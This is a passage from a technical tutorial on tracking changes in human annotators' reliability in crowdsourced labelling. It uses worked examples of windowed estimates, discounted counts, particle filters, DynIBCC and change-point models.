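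Few teams start answering every question backwards, but a whole team can easily do so for one type of item. Suppose three annotators are each 90% accurate, and a revised guideline in week 7 leads all of them to treat one fifth of the items as the opposite class. They apply the wrong rule as carefully as they applied the right one, so each now gives the wrong label on 90% of those items. Their accuracy falls to 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%. If the affected items are evenly split between yes and no, then:

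- Every pair of annotators still agrees on 82% of items.
- Each annotator still says yes half the time.
- Every combination of votes is as common as before.

No analysis of these labels could detect the change, however many items there were. The model would still estimate each annotator's accuracy at 90% and predict that 97.2% of its final labels are right, when only 78.3% are. It would give unanimous labels a 99.9% probability of being right, although one in five of them is wrong.

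Expert labels from before week 7 would make the problem worse, because they would confirm the 90% figure. Thirty randomly chosen expert labels from after the change would quickly reveal the problem, showing six or seven wrong final labels where the model predicts about one.

### Trackers that learn from their own answers

Updating the weights during the project does not solve this problem if the updates depend on the tracker's own answers. The model in *A Light-weight, Effective and Efficient Model for Label Aggregation in Crowdsourcing* (2022) estimates the true label of one item at a time and updates its annotator ratings after each one. This is fast and needs no expert, but any such method can end up rating annotators against a wrong consensus. In the misread-guideline example, an annotator who worked out the correct rule would start to disagree with the consensus, and their labels would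 then count for less.

A tracker can also get stuck on one annotator. Suppose a simple tracker scores annotators by how often they match its final labels, and B has a weight of 2.944 from early expert labels. B outweighs A and C together, so the final label is always B's. In week 7, B starts nearly guessing but still matches every final label, while A matches only 53% of them and C 52%. The tracker therefore raises B's rating and lowers the other two, and its accuracy stays at 55% for the rest of the project.

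Bonald and Combes avoid this problem by comparing each annotator's labels with the other annotators' labels, giving recent items more weight. From week 7, B would agree less with both A and C, which would identify B as the weak annotator. But their method also needs independent errors and annotators who are mostly right. With ten annotators, the average error rate must be below 40%. The method would miss the misread guideline too, because agreement does not change, so only expert labels collected throughout the project protect against that error.

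### Expert labels from one period only

Projects often collect expert labels during training, when annotators may be at their best. In *Effects of Instructional Set and Experimenter Influence On Observer Reliability*, Taplin and Reid (1973) trained 18 students to code videotaped behaviour of mothers and children until they matched a prepared answer key at least 70% of the time on two consecutive days. When the students moved on to what they believed was real data collection, their agreement with the key fell abruptly, by an average of 16%, and then stayed fairly level. In one group, agreement rose on two announced spot-check days and fell again afterwards.

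In a static model, early expert labels may have too little effect or too much, depending on their weight. Suppose all 60 expert labels in the running example come from week 1, when B gets 57 of them right. If each counts once, the model estimates B's accuracy at about 77% and its final labels still match majority vote, because the other 1,140 items outweigh the expert-labelled ones. If each counts 19 times, so that the expert-labelled items make up half the evidence, the estimate rises above 90%. The final labels then match B's in every week, and 55% of them are correct in the second half. Giving expert labels extra weight is therefore risky unless they cover the whole project.

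### Drift in one class

Some of the supernova volunteers Simpson studied changed how they judged real supernovae but not how they judged other objects. Others changed in different directions on the two. A single accuracy figure doesn't show these differences, and it is easy to mistake the direction of their effect on the labels.

Suppose B stays 95% accurate on items whose true answer is no but falls from 95% to 55% on those whose true answer is yes. B's yes labels remain trustworthy, because B still rarely gives them to items whose true answer is no. Their weight falls only from ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.944 to ln(0.55/0.05) = 2.398. B's no labels lose most of their value, because B now gives them to 45% of items whose true answer is yes. Their weight falls from 2.944 to ln(0.95/0.45) = 0.747.

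A static model averages the two periods and uses 2.708 for a yes from B and 1.335 for a no. If A and C are as before, the model labels 54% of items yes in the first half and 45% in the second, although the true share is 50% throughout. Someone studying how common the positive class is would report a decline that never happened. The warning sign is the fall in B's own share of yes labels, from 50% to 30%. With expert-labelled items of both classes from each period, the project can re-estimate the row that changed and correct each period's total separately.

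### Harder items that look like drift

The calculation for three annotators whose accuracy falls from 90% to 60% did not depend on the order of the items. If the same annotators were always 90% accurate on easy items and 60% accurate on hard ones, with equal numbers of each, the static model would again estimate their accuracy at 79%. Mixed difficulty and shared drift break conditional independence in the same way, so they cannot be distinguished in pooled data.

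Dates distinguish changes in annotator reliability from differences in item difficulty only if easy and hard items are evenly mixed over time. Taplin and Reid found that agreement with the answer key was lower on segments with more varied behaviour (a correlation of −0.52). Because everyone watched the segments in the order they were filmed, harder material may explain part of the drop after training. It is less likely to explain the rise on spot-check days, since the groups without announced checks showed no significant rise.

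The items used in training also matter. Mitchell (1979), in *Interobserver Agreement, Reliability, and Generalizability of Data Collected in Observational Studies*, describes an experiment in which observers trained on predictable conversations became less accurate when they later coded unpredictable ones, while those trained on unpredictable conversations did not. Having few labels from each annotator adds to the problem. In the full supernova data, volunteers had made only 322 classifications of real supernovae, compared with 43,941 of other objects. Simpson and colleagues point out that someone who had seen only a few supernovae might have seen only easy or only hard ones, which would bias their estimated confusion matrix.

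The cause of a change in reliability often doesn't matter for choosing weights. In the animal experiment, updating the weights helped even though the image classifiers never changed and only the mix of animals did. The cause does matter when deciding whether to retrain or replace an annotator, because neither will make the items easier. Updating the weights by date also fails when easy and hard items arrive in the same week, which calls for a model with separate reliabilities for easy and hard items.

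### Symptoms and remedies

If a plot of agreement shows a sudden change, the simplest remedy is to fit the static model separately before and after it. In the running example, this recovers B's 95% and 55%, but each estimate uses half as many items. Gradual changes, or changes at an unknown date, require a dynamic model.

| Failure | Symptom in the annotators' labels | What later expert labels show | Remedy |
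|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator drifts | Only that annotator's agreement with the others changes | One annotator's error rate has changed | Fit each period separately, or use a dynamic model |
| Several decline together, with independent errors | All agreement rates fall | Final labels are less accurate than their probabilities imply | The same, and audit each period |
| Annotators drift in opposite directions | One annotator's agreement with a steady colleague falls while another's rises | The steady annotator is less accurate than the model's estimate | The same, with majority vote as a check |
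| Everyone adopts the same wrong rule | None | Unanimous labels are often wrong | Correct the guideline and relabel the affected items |
| A tracker follows one annotator | One rating nears 100% while the others near chance | The top-rated annotator is often wrong | Score annotators against each other and the expert, not against the final labels |
| Expert labels cover only one period | Agreement in other periods doesn't fit the measured accuracies | Accuracy differs from the early measurement | Add expert labels from the missing periods |
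| Drift affects one class | The annotator's share of yes labels shifts | Errors rise mainly in one class | Re-estimate both rows of the matrix and correct totals by period |
| Items get harder | Agreement falls on new items but not on repeated ones | Errors are concentrated in hard items | Randomise the order and model difficulty |

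## Tracking one annotator from occasional expert checks

The simplest way to track an annotator whose reliability changes is to estimate their current accuracy as the share of their last w expert-checked labels that match the expert's. This requires no other annotators and no assumption that errors are independent, but the analyst has to choose w.

### How long the window should be

A short window gives a noisy estimate. A long one reaches back to a time when the annotator's accuracy was different. Suppose accuracy is near p and falls by d with every check. The random error of the estimate then has a variance of p(1 − p)/w. The checks in the window are about w/2 checks old on average, so the estimate is also too high by about wd/2. The expected squared error is the sum

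p(1 − p)/w + (wd/2)²

Raising w shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The total is smallest when

w = [2p(1 − p)/d²]^(1/3)

If an annotator's accuracy falls steadily from 90% to 70% over 1,000 items and an expert checks every 20th item, the fall spans 50 checks, so the drop per check, d, is 0.004. With p = 0.8, the formula gives a window of about 27 checks.

| Window | Random error | Error from lag | Typical total error |
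|---|---|---|---|
| 5 checks | 17.9 points | 1.0 | 17.9 |
| 15 checks | 10.3 points | 3.0 | 10.8 |
| 27 checks | 7.7 points | 5.4 | 9.4 |
| 40 checks | 6.3 points | 8.0 | 10.2 |
| 50 checks | 5.7 points | 10.0 | 11.5 |

Even with the best window, the estimate is typically off by more than 9 points, nearly half of the whole decline. The error shrinks only with the cube root of the number of checks, so halving it takes eight times as many checks, or 400 on these 1,000 items, compared with four times as many for a stable annotator.

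The formula also depends on d, which nobody knows in advance. Mazzetto and colleagues prove a bound with the same two parts for agreement rates between annotators. They explain that overestimating the drift means discarding useful data, and underestimating it means keeping outdated data. In the example, a moderate mistake makes little difference, since every window from 15 to 40 checks comes within 1.5 points of the best.

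Estimating d accurately from the checks themselves is nearly impossible. A straight line fitted to all 50 checks would estimate the 20-point fall with a standard error of nearly 20 points. Mazzetto and colleagues avoid estimating the drift rate by comparing the results from windows of different lengths and adjusting the window when they differ. Their method uses agreement rates, which they can estimate from all the shared items. With only a few dozen expert checks, such a comparison will seldom detect anything but a large change.

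Many projects don't use a window. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025) suggests keeping one accuracy per annotator, based on agreement with expert labels where they exist. This running accuracy, the share of all checks so far that the annotator got right, is the best choice for a stable annotator, but it responds more slowly to changes as the record grows. *A Dataset for the Validation of Truth Inference Algorithms* (2024) reports that real crowd workers' accuracy on a single set of tasks sometimes differed from their overall accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. Small sets can produce such gaps by chance. If a set had five items, an annotator with a steady accuracy of 80% would fall that far short about once in 150 sets.

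### Discounted counts

An analyst can gradually reduce the weight of old checks instead of dropping them all at once. The analyst keeps two running totals, one of all checks and one of the checks the annotator got right. At each new check, the analyst multiplies both totals by a discount λ slightly below 1, then adds 1 to the total of all checks and, if the annotator was right, 1 to the correct total. The estimated accuracy is the correct total divided by the total of all checks. When λ = 1, this estimate equals the running accuracy.

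A discount of (w − 1)/(w + 1) gives the same random error and the same average age of the evidence as a window of w checks. For w = 27 that is 26/28, or about 0.93. During a steady decline the two methods are therefore equally good. They differ after a sudden change, such as annotator B's fall from 95% to 55% in the running example. With five checks a week, B's estimated accuracy would on average be:

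| End of week | All checks so far | Last 27 checks | Discount of 0.93 | Last 10 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 89% | 88% | 82% | 75% |
| 8 | 85% | 80% | 73% | 55% |
| 9 | 82% | 73% | 67% | 55% |
| 10 | 79% | 65% | 63% | 55% |
| 12 | 75% | 55% | 59% | 55% |

Discounting reacts sooner than the 27-check window but takes longer to adjust fully, because old checks always keep some weight. The 10-check window reaches the right level within two weeks, but its random error is about 16 points.

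The final labels are affected less than the estimates. If the accuracies of A and C are known, the best final label is B's when B's estimated accuracy is above about 90%, the majority label when it is between 63% and 90%, and A's when it is below 63%. From week 7, the majority label is correct on 76.9% of items and A's on 80%. An estimate of 73% for B in week 9 therefore leads to using the majority label instead of A's, which gives about three fewer correct labels per 100 items.

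These methods are all filters, which use only past checks. A project that doesn't need its labels until the end can also use later checks, which is called smoothing. A window centred on the item has no lag during a steady decline. In the 1,000-item example, a centred window of 27 checks has a typical error of 7.7 points instead of 9.4. But it blurs a sudden change, making B look worse in week 6 and better in week 7 than B was.

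Early in an annotator's record, pseudo-counts affect the estimate more than the window does. *Forecasting Crowd Work Quality via Multi-dimensional Features of Workers* (Jung and Lease, 2015) lists three versions from earlier research. If an annotator's first three answers are all correct, adding half a correct and half a wrong answer gives an estimate of 88%, adding 16 correct and one wrong gives 95%, and adding one correct and 16 wrong gives 20%.

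### A hidden state behind each label

Windows and discounts ignore the order of right and wrong answers, except that recent ones count for more. Jung, Park and Lease (2014), in *Predicting Next Label Quality*, illustrate what this misses with two imaginary workers, where 1 is a correct label and 0 a wrong one:

- Alice: 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0
- Bob: 0 0 0 0 1 0 1 1 1 1

Alice and Bob are both 50% accurate. But each one's next label will probably be right, Alice's because she alternates between being right and wrong, and Bob's because he has improved.

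Their model gives each worker a hidden state x that changes with every label:

x_t = c + φx_(t−1) + noise

probability that label t is correct = 1 / (1 + e^(−x_t))

The second line is the logistic transform, which turns any number into a probability. A state of 0 means 50%, 1 means 73%, and −1 means 27%. The parameter φ controls how the state at one label affects the state at the next. When φ is close to 1, good and bad spells last. When φ is 0, the previous state has no influence, and when φ is negative, the worker tends to alternate between good and bad. The offset c shifts the state up or down at each step. If φ is between −1 and 1, the state settles around c/(1 − φ).

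Leaving out the noise and starting both workers at x = −1 with c = 0.1, the model gives:

| Worker | φ | First three states | Chance of a correct label | Long-run level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | −0.9 | 1.00, −0.80, 0.82 | 73%, 31%, 69% | 51% |
| Bob | 0.9 | −0.80, −0.62, −0.46 | 31%, 35%, 39% | 73% |

(The paper prints −0.5 for Bob's first state, an arithmetic slip that carries over into the next two.)

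Jung and colleagues tested the model on crowd workers' relevance judgments of web pages. They describe a dataset of 63 workers with an average of 163 labels each, but mention 73 workers in their results. After seeing which of a worker's first ten labels were right, the model predicted, one at a time, whether each later label would be right. It did better than the worker's running accuracy for most workers. On log loss, a score that penalises confident mistakes most heavily, it did better for all but seven. Letting the model skip predictions close to 50% raised its accuracy from 65% to 82%, though it then predicted fewer labels, and skipping did not improve predictions based on running accuracy.

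A second test on the same source of data makes the advantage look small. Jung and Lease compared several forecasts for 54 workers:

| Forecast of the next label | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Running accuracy | 59.9% |
| Hidden-state model of 2014 | 62.1% |
| Thirteen features combined | 80.2% |

When running accuracy is used as a yes/no forecast, it predicts "correct" every time for any worker whose accuracy is above 50%. The hidden-state model therefore beat a nearly trivial rule by about two points. The combined forecast used the hidden-state model's parameters as three of its features. The others included whether the current label was right, how long it took, and how familiar the worker was with the topic. The combined forecast beat the 2014 model for 50 of the 54 workers.

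In both tests the forecasts could use expert labels for every earlier item, and a project with that many expert labels would not need non-expert annotators. When Jung and Lease gave a similar combined model only 15 expert labels per worker, it got about 60% of its forecasts right.

Sparse checks also hide the patterns that the hidden-state model is meant to exploit. With φ = 0.9, the influence of one state on the state 20 labels later is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so when every 20th item is checked, one result is little help in predicting the next. Checking at regular intervals can also mislead. An expert who checked every 20th of Alice's labels would find them all wrong, but would find them all right by starting one label earlier. Placing the checks at random prevents this, but doesn't recover the pattern between neighbouring labels. The checks can then reveal only slow drift, which discounted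 counts track about as well as the hidden-state model, using one parameter instead of three.

### SFilter and weighted samples

*A Probabilistic Framework to Learn from Multiple Annotators with Time-Varying Accuracy* (Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider, 2010) proposed an earlier method, SFilter. It treats accuracy as a random walk, in which each value is the previous one plus a random step. This corresponds to c = 0 and φ = 1 in the 2014 model, so accuracy has no long-run level to return to.

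SFilter follows the walk with a particle filter. *TurKPF* (Petuchowski and Lease, 2014), which uses one in software for managing crowd work, explains that a particle filter stores samples from a probability distribution instead of a formula for it. Each sample, or particle, is one possible value of the annotator's accuracy. More particles approximate the true distribution more closely.

Real filters use hundreds or thousands of particles, but three are enough to show the calculation. Suppose they start with equal weights and the next check finds that the annotator made a mistake. Each particle's weight is multiplied by the probability of a mistake at that accuracy, and the weights are then rescaled to add up to 1:

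| Possible accuracy | Weight before | Probability of a mistake | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 33% | 5% | 7% |
| 75% | 33% | 25% | 33% |
| 55% | 33% | 45% | 60% |

The average accuracy falls from 75% to 64%. Before the next check, the filter moves every particle by a small random amount so the estimate can follow a change in the annotator's accuracy. It also usually replaces particles that have almost no weight with copies of heavier ones.

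The typical size of these moves, like the window length, determines how much weight older checks get. For an annotator near 80%, moves of about 3 percentage points per check give past checks roughly the same weights as a discount of 0.93. The particle filter's advantages are that it also shows how uncertain the estimate is and can rule out impossible values such as 105%.

Sources disagree about whether SFilter needs expert labels. Donmez and colleagues, who invented it, report that it tracks an annotator's true accuracy "quite well in the absence of gold standard labels". Jung and Lease, in their work on limited supervision, list it among methods that assume an expert label for every item. The inventors' account is the better evidence. But without expert labels, information about one annotator must come from elsewhere, such as the other annotators' labels, so SFilter used this way is a joint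 estimation method rather than a tracker of one annotator at a time.

Jung and colleagues object that SFilter's drift parameters were fixed in advance instead of learned, and that it was tested only in simulations. They argue that a random walk doesn't fit the real workers they observed, one of whom got steadily worse while another improved. The lack of real data is a serious weakness, but the fixed parameters are easier to defend when checks are scarce. Jung and colleagues note that right/wrong outcomes carry little information about a hidden state, and a few dozen checks would hardly be enough to estimate c, φ and the size of the noise accurately. A random walk also suits a lasting fall like B's better than a model with φ below 1, which predicts that B will recover.

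### Choosing whom to ask next

SFilter uses its estimates to decide which annotators should label the next item. In Donmez and colleagues' experiments, this clearly beat taking the majority vote of all annotators, and it needed only a moderate number of labels. The running example doesn't involve this choice because all three annotators label every item, but a project that pays per label could save money by asking only some of its annotators.

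Choosing annotators by their record creates a new problem, because an annotator who gets no work produces no new evidence. Mou and colleagues faced it in a system that sends each case either to an automatic classifier or to a fallible human. The best rule is to send a case to the human whenever

probability that the human is right at time t ≥ the classifier's probability for its most likely answer

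Their system estimates the left-hand side with a recurrent neural network, a model that carries information from one case to the next. Its inputs are the case and whether the human's most recent checked answer was right. In use, the second input can be updated only for cases the system sent to the human. For the cases in between, the system keeps the last known result.

Mou and colleagues tested the system on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, with simulated humans whose accuracy drifted. Some of the drift curves came from real crowd workers. The system consistently outperformed an ordinary system that ignored time. However, if a human gets fewer cases after making a mistake, the system may take a while to detect that they have recovered. Sending everyone a small random share of the work, whatever their record, keeps the evidence up to date.

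### When separate tracking is enough

Tracking each annotator separately is the only option when every item has one label. It is also practical when a project needs to act while labelling is under way. Jung and Lease point out that workers rarely label the same item at the same time, and few would wait for the others to finish, so agreement can't be measured in time to guide the next assignment. Because separate tracking compares each annotator's labels with the expert's, it also catches mistakes that annotators share, such as misreading a guideline.

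A few expert checks give only an imprecise estimate of an annotator's accuracy. In week 8 of the running example, five expert checks measure B's accuracy with a standard error of 22 points. A and B also label 100 items in common that week. If A is known to be steady at 80% and their errors are independent, their agreement rate gives B's accuracy with a standard error of about 8 points. Matching that would take 36 expert checks, more than the project can afford in the whole second half. But the estimate from agreement is reliable only if the assumption about A holds, and checking that assumption still takes expert labels.

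## Estimating true labels and changing reliability together

Using agreement with A to measure B's accuracy requires knowing how accurate A is. A joint model estimates the true labels and every annotator's changing reliability together, so A's accuracy doesn't have to be known in advance, and all 3,600 labels in the running example contribute to the estimates.

The most complete model of this kind is DynIBCC, a dynamic version of IBCC. Simpson and colleagues introduced it in 2012, and Simpson developed it further in a 2014 thesis. DynIBCC keeps IBCC's class shares and pseudo-counts, but lets each annotator's confusion matrix change from one label to the next.

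### The steps of DynIBCC

The model measures time separately for each annotator, by numbering their labels in the order they gave them. One annotator may be at step 40 and another at step 900 when they label the same item. The model doesn't use dates, so a month's break counts the same as a one-second pause.

For each true class, the log-odds of each response follow a random walk:

log-odds at step t = log-odds at step t − 1 + random change

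The random change has an average of zero and a variance q, the drift variance. The model then fits everything in a loop:

1. Start with provisional probabilities for the true labels and pseudo-counts for each annotator.
2. Go forward through each annotator's labels. Before each one, widen the uncertainty about the confusion matrix to allow for drift. Then add the new label to the counts.
3. Go backward through the same labels, correcting earlier estimates in the light of later ones.
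4. Estimate the true labels again, using each annotator's confusion matrix at the moment they labelled the item.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the estimates settle.

Step 4 is the E-step of static IBCC with one change. The support for true class j is

ln pⱼ + sum over annotators of ln πₖ,ₜ(j, yᵢₖ)

where t is the step at which annotator k labelled item i. As in static IBCC, the model averages each logarithm over its plausible values. This is how a yes from B can outweigh two noes in week 3 but not in week 10.

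Steps 2 and 4 use the expert labels. For an expert-labelled item, the model keeps the probability of the expert's answer at 1 throughout, so an annotator's label on that item updates only the row of their confusion matrix for that answer. If an item without an expert label is 70% likely to be a yes, the model divides the update between the "yes" and "no" rows in a ratio of 7 to 3, provided that its estimates of the two rows are equally uncertain.

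In a static model, an expert label from week 1 affects the reliability estimate for week 12 as much as one from week 11 does. In DynIBCC, its influence fades with the number of labels in between. This is another reason to spread expert labels over the whole project.

### One update by hand

Suppose an annotator's counts for items whose true answer is yes are a = 8 correct and b = 2 wrong, including pseudo-counts. Their estimated accuracy on these items is 80%. The model converts the counts into log-odds η and a variance r:

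η = ln(a/b) = ln 4 = 1.386

r = 1/a + 1/b = 0.125 + 0.5 = 0.625

Possible drift doesn't change the best estimate, but it makes that estimate less certain. With a drift variance of 0.2, the total variance rises to 0.825. Converting back gives smaller counts in the same proportion:

a = (1 + e^η) / (r + q) = 5 / 0.825 = 6.06

b = (1 + e^(−η)) / (r + q) = 1.25 / 0.825 = 1.52

If the annotator's next label is wrong, b rises to 2.52 and the estimated accuracy falls to 6.06/8.58, or 70.7%. In a static model the counts would be 8 and 3, giving 72.7%.

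Adding drift variance therefore amounts to discounting old labels, because it multiplies both counts by r/(r + q), which is 0.76 here. Unlike a fixed discount, it reduces the counts of long records by a larger proportion. Counts of 80 and 20 would shrink to 19.0 and 4.8, since even a long past record is weak evidence about present reliability if reliability can change this quickly.

Simpson and colleagues' formula for the variance that remains after a label appears to have a misplaced bracket, because it gives zero whenever the true label is known. Simpson's thesis gives a corrected version, which is the better one to use when programming the method.

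### How much drift to allow

With a constant drift variance, an annotator's counts stop growing once each new label adds as much as the discount removes. If their accuracy is p, the total count n then satisfies

n(n − 1) = 1 / [q × p(1 − p)]

For an annotator who is about 80% accurate, on items whose true labels are known, this gives:

| Drift variance q | Total count n | Random error of estimated accuracy | Labels needed to register half of a sudden change |
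|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6 | 12 points | about 4 |
| 0.005 | 36 | 5 points | about 25 |
| 0.0005 | 112 | 3 points | about 78 |

If the drift variance is too high, a few chance errors look like a collapse in reliability, and the final labels depend on noise. If it is too low, the model behaves like a static one and keeps giving too much weight to an annotator who has stopped paying attention. In the running example, each annotator gives 100 labels a week, so even with the slowest setting in the table, the estimate would reflect half of B's fall within a week if the true labels were known, but it takes longer when they are uncertain.

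DynIBCC doesn't use a constant. It sets the drift variance after each label by checking whether the annotator has become less predictable:

q = the increase in p(1 − p) caused by the latest label, or 0 if there is no increase

In the worked update, p(1 − p) rises from 0.16 to 0.207 after the error, so the model adds 0.047 before the next label. After a correct label, p(1 − p) would have fallen and the model would have added nothing. Simpson rejected a rule that maximizes the probability of the latest label, because a single label contains little information. Another alternative needed a slow numerical search at every step.

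The chosen rule follows declines faster than improvements. When a good annotator starts guessing, each mistake raises p(1 − p), and the model gives earlier labels less weight. But p(1 − p) mostly falls when a guesser improves, so the old guesses keep nearly all their weight. With no discounting, an annotator who got 50 of the first 100 labels right and 85 of the next 100 would still have an estimated accuracy of 67.5%. In Simpson's simulations, the model's estimates fell quickly when annotators got worse, but rose gradually over many labels when they improved.

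With a constant drift variance of 0.005, the estimates fluctuated more than with the adaptive rule, and sudden changes looked less sharp. The model followed gradual improvements faster but dated them too early. Simpson preferred the adaptive rule after comparing plots of the estimates, but did not report how the choice affected the final labels.

Both versions add the same drift variance to every row of the confusion matrix, even though an annotator's reliability may change on only one class. This matters most when a class is rare. If one item in twenty is positive, the model discounts the evidence in the row for positive items about twenty times for each new label on a positive item.

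### Filtering for live decisions, smoothing for finished data

The forward pass is a filter, so its estimate at each point uses only the labels up to then. A project deciding today whether to give an annotator more work can't do better than this, because no later labels exist yet. Filtering and smoothing give the same estimate for an annotator's most recent label.

Once labelling has finished, the backward pass can improve every earlier estimate. For a single row with known true labels, the correction is

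smoothed log-odds = filtered log-odds + r/(r + q) × (smoothed log-odds one step later − filtered log-odds)

In the worked update, the error lowers the log-odds from 1.386 to 0.879. If the annotator gave no later labels, smoothing also applies 76% of that drop to the previous step, lowering the estimate there from 80% to 73.2%. With no drift variance, smoothing would apply the whole drop to the previous step, and both steps would have the static model's estimate of 72.7%.

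Like a centred window, smoothing blurs sudden changes. In Simpson's simulations, the model also underestimated annotators' accuracy during short good spells, when some were accurate for only about 200 labels between two periods of guessing.

Hidden repeats need care when fitting the model because IBCC accepts only one label per annotator for each item. The reason for this limit is that a person's two answers to the same item are likely to be related. Simpson and colleagues suggest that a dynamic model could treat two answers as separate evidence if many labels lie between them, but they don't specify how many would be enough.

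### What the first paper found

Simpson and colleagues ran DynIBCC on the Galaxy Zoo supernova data and plotted how the confusion matrices of four volunteers changed. Each volunteer had classified between 20,869 and 29,651 objects. The first drifted initially and then fluctuated slightly. The second gave the most confident "supernova" score steadily less often, both to supernovae and to other objects. The third changed sharply on objects that were not supernovae and later returned to roughly the earlier pattern. The fourth changed suddenly and then settled.

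These counts are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, which describes a dataset of 26,558 labels from all volunteers combined. Either the plots used more data, or the counts include labels that were not fed to the model. Similar plots in Simpson's thesis cover about 200 to 800 labels per volunteer.

The plots show estimated changes in the volunteers' reliability, and the true changes are unknown. Simpson and colleagues attribute some of the early movement to the model moving away from its initial pseudo-counts, and some of the small fluctuations to unusually easy items. They consider the sustained shifts more likely to be real. Changes to the website or its image processing could also have caused these shifts.

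The paper does not compare the accuracy of the dynamic and static models.

### Does it improve the final labels?

Simpson's thesis does make the comparison. As the AUCs given earlier show, DynIBCC did much better than static IBCC when simulated annotators changed, but only slightly better on the supernova data. The Brier scores follow the same pattern (lower is better):

| Data | Static IBCC | DynIBCC |
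|---|---|---|
| Simulated, no changes | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Simulated, sudden changes | 0.076 | 0.007 |
| Simulated, gradual changes | 0.131 | 0.011 |
| Supernovae, equal classes | 0.146 | 0.136 |
| Supernovae, 23% positive | 0.166 | 0.160 |

The first row is reassuring because the dynamic model did no worse when no annotator's reliability changed. But these simulations favoured the model because every item had labels from 15 annotators, which made the true labels easy to infer even while some annotators were guessing.

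Volunteers in the supernova data had contributed only five to eight labels each on average, although a few had contributed far more. Five labels are too few to show a change in reliability, so the dynamic model then relies mostly on its pseudo-counts. This may be another reason why the gain was so small.

The thesis also describes an entry in a 2012 contest to judge whether documents were relevant to search queries, but it did not compare static and dynamic models of reliability. Simpson combined 2,500 crowd labels with automatically extracted text features and reached an AUC of 0.806. The comparison method, which treated every crowd label as correct, scored 0.774. When Simpson later ran DynIBCC with the correct answers supplied, workers' estimated accuracies ranged from about 35% to 96%. Some workers improved, and four got worse before they stopped working.

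A separate experiment used 600 of the contest's documents and simulated workers who began guessing after 10 to 25 rounds. A system that assigned documents and replaced poor workers reached an average AUC of 0.69 with DynIBCC and 0.67 with static IBCC. The small difference reflects hiring decisions as well as aggregation. When Simpson repeated the experiment with artificial document features, DynIBCC was again better on average, but static IBCC's best and worst runs were both better than DynIBCC's.

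The thesis gives strong evidence that DynIBCC works when annotators change a lot and items have many labels, but only weak evidence that it improves labels from real annotators.

### Later models

The more recent *Attention-Aware Answers of the Crowd* (Tu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) assumes that a typical worker's attention rises during a warm-up and then declines. Its model fits such a curve to each worker. It also uses the content of the items, assuming that similar items tend to have similar labels. A curve with one peak needs few parameters, but it can't represent a worker whose attention recovers after a break.

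In eight comparisons, the attention curve raised accuracy by 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points over the same model with constant attention. However, Tu and colleagues generated the workers' labels from curves of the kind the model assumed. They tested only the constant version on the original labels, so the results don't show whether real workers follow such a curve.

Mazzetto and colleagues' adaptive window does not assume any particular pattern of drift. It starts with the latest item and doubles in length until the agreement rates change noticeably. In a simulation with three annotators and 20,000 items, a different annotator was the least reliable in each of three periods. The method shortened its window after each change, but only once it had collected enough new items.

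That delay would be a problem in a small project. With the settings from their experiments, the method detects a fall like the one in agreement between A and B only when the shorter window contains at least 256 items, which is more than two and a half weeks of the running example. The method is also a filter, handles only yes/no labels, and in its basic form doesn't use expert labels. The one-pass model in *A Light-weight, Effective and Efficient Model for Label Aggregation in Crowdsourcing* is even simpler. It describes each annotator with a single changing accuracy, so it can't represent drift that affects only one class.

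The closest work from 2026 addresses a related problem, deciding when to hand a case to a person whose reliability varies. Mou and colleagues describe their own system and two others from that year. One of the others treats accuracy as a function of how much work the person has already done, and the second allows the available experts and their reliability to change from round to round. These systems decide whom to ask, whereas DynIBCC combines the answers of annotators who have labelled the same items.

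### Time blocks, change points and hidden states

A project can often handle drift without DynIBCC. The easiest alternative is to divide the labels into blocks along existing batch boundaries and fit a static model to each block. In Abdulmumin and colleagues' Setswana project, agreement fell most after the fourth batch, so a reasonable first attempt would be to estimate one set of confusion matrices for batches 1 to 4 and another for batches 5 to 7.

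Short blocks give noisy estimates. In the first half of the running example, the standard error of B's accuracy, estimated from agreement alone, is about 8 points for a one-week block and about 3 points for a six-week block. Longer blocks can mix good and bad periods. With four-week blocks, weeks 5 to 8 would combine two weeks when B is 95% accurate with two when B is 55% accurate, and the model would use 75% for all four.

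Shared priors make short blocks more usable. The analyst first fits the model to the whole project, then gives each block pseudo-counts that match the annotator's overall record. Simpson proposes similar pooling between annotators. Suppose B's overall accuracy is 75%, but B gets only 55 of 100 items right in week 7. Pseudo-counts worth 20 labels give an estimate of (55 + 15)/120, or 58%. If they are worth 100 labels, the estimate is 65%, which hides half of B's fall in accuracy.

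Blocks also don't provide an estimate for the future. Mou and colleagues had this problem with a version of their system that used separate settings for each time step. They needed an extra rule, such as reusing the last setting, to apply it beyond the period covered by the training data.

A change-point model estimates where the boundary between blocks is. For each possible date, the analyst fits one static model to the labels before it and another to the labels after it, and compares the log-likelihoods. In the running example, putting the boundary at the end of week 6 raises the log-likelihood by about 51 compared with a single static model. The Bayesian information criterion, a common penalty for complexity, subtracts about 3.5 for each additional parameter, or 14 for three new accuracies and a date, which the gain easily exceeds. The date is also clear, since a boundary one week late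 would lose about 16 of the 51.

Smaller changes are much harder to find. If B fell from 80% to 70%, the expected gain would be only about 3, which is less than the penalty, so the static model would be selected. Gradual drift is also a poor fit, because approximating a slope takes several boundaries. Mazzetto and colleagues point out that change-point methods generally depend on an assumption about how changes are distributed over time, or on a penalty that limits the number of changes.

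A hidden Markov model suits annotators who switch back and forth between states, such as attentive and inattentive. It gives each annotator a confusion matrix for each state and a probability of moving between states. Suppose an annotator is 95% accurate when attentive and 55% accurate when inattentive, and has a 1% chance of switching before each label. If the probability of inattention starts at 1%, one error raises it to 8%, a second error in a row to 48%, and a third to 89%. A run of correct answers lowers it again.

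A model in which annotators switch between discrete states of reliability could detect a lapse of twenty items that a block or a slow random walk would average away. It also uses all of an annotator's attentive periods to estimate the same confusion matrix, while DynIBCC has to learn the annotator's good behaviour again after each lapse. Such a model seems well suited to Simpson's simulated annotators, who moved between accurate work and guessing, but the thesis did not test one. The main difficulty is choosing the states. An annotator who improves slowly doesn't have two fixed levels, and there may be too few expert labels to show how many states there are.

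### Choosing between static and dynamic models

The choice between models should depend on how well each one predicts expert labels that were not used to fit it. The analyst can test this by cross-fitting, with expert labels chosen at random from every period. For each held-out item, the analyst records the natural logarithm of the probability that each model assigned to the expert's label, then sums each model's scores by period.

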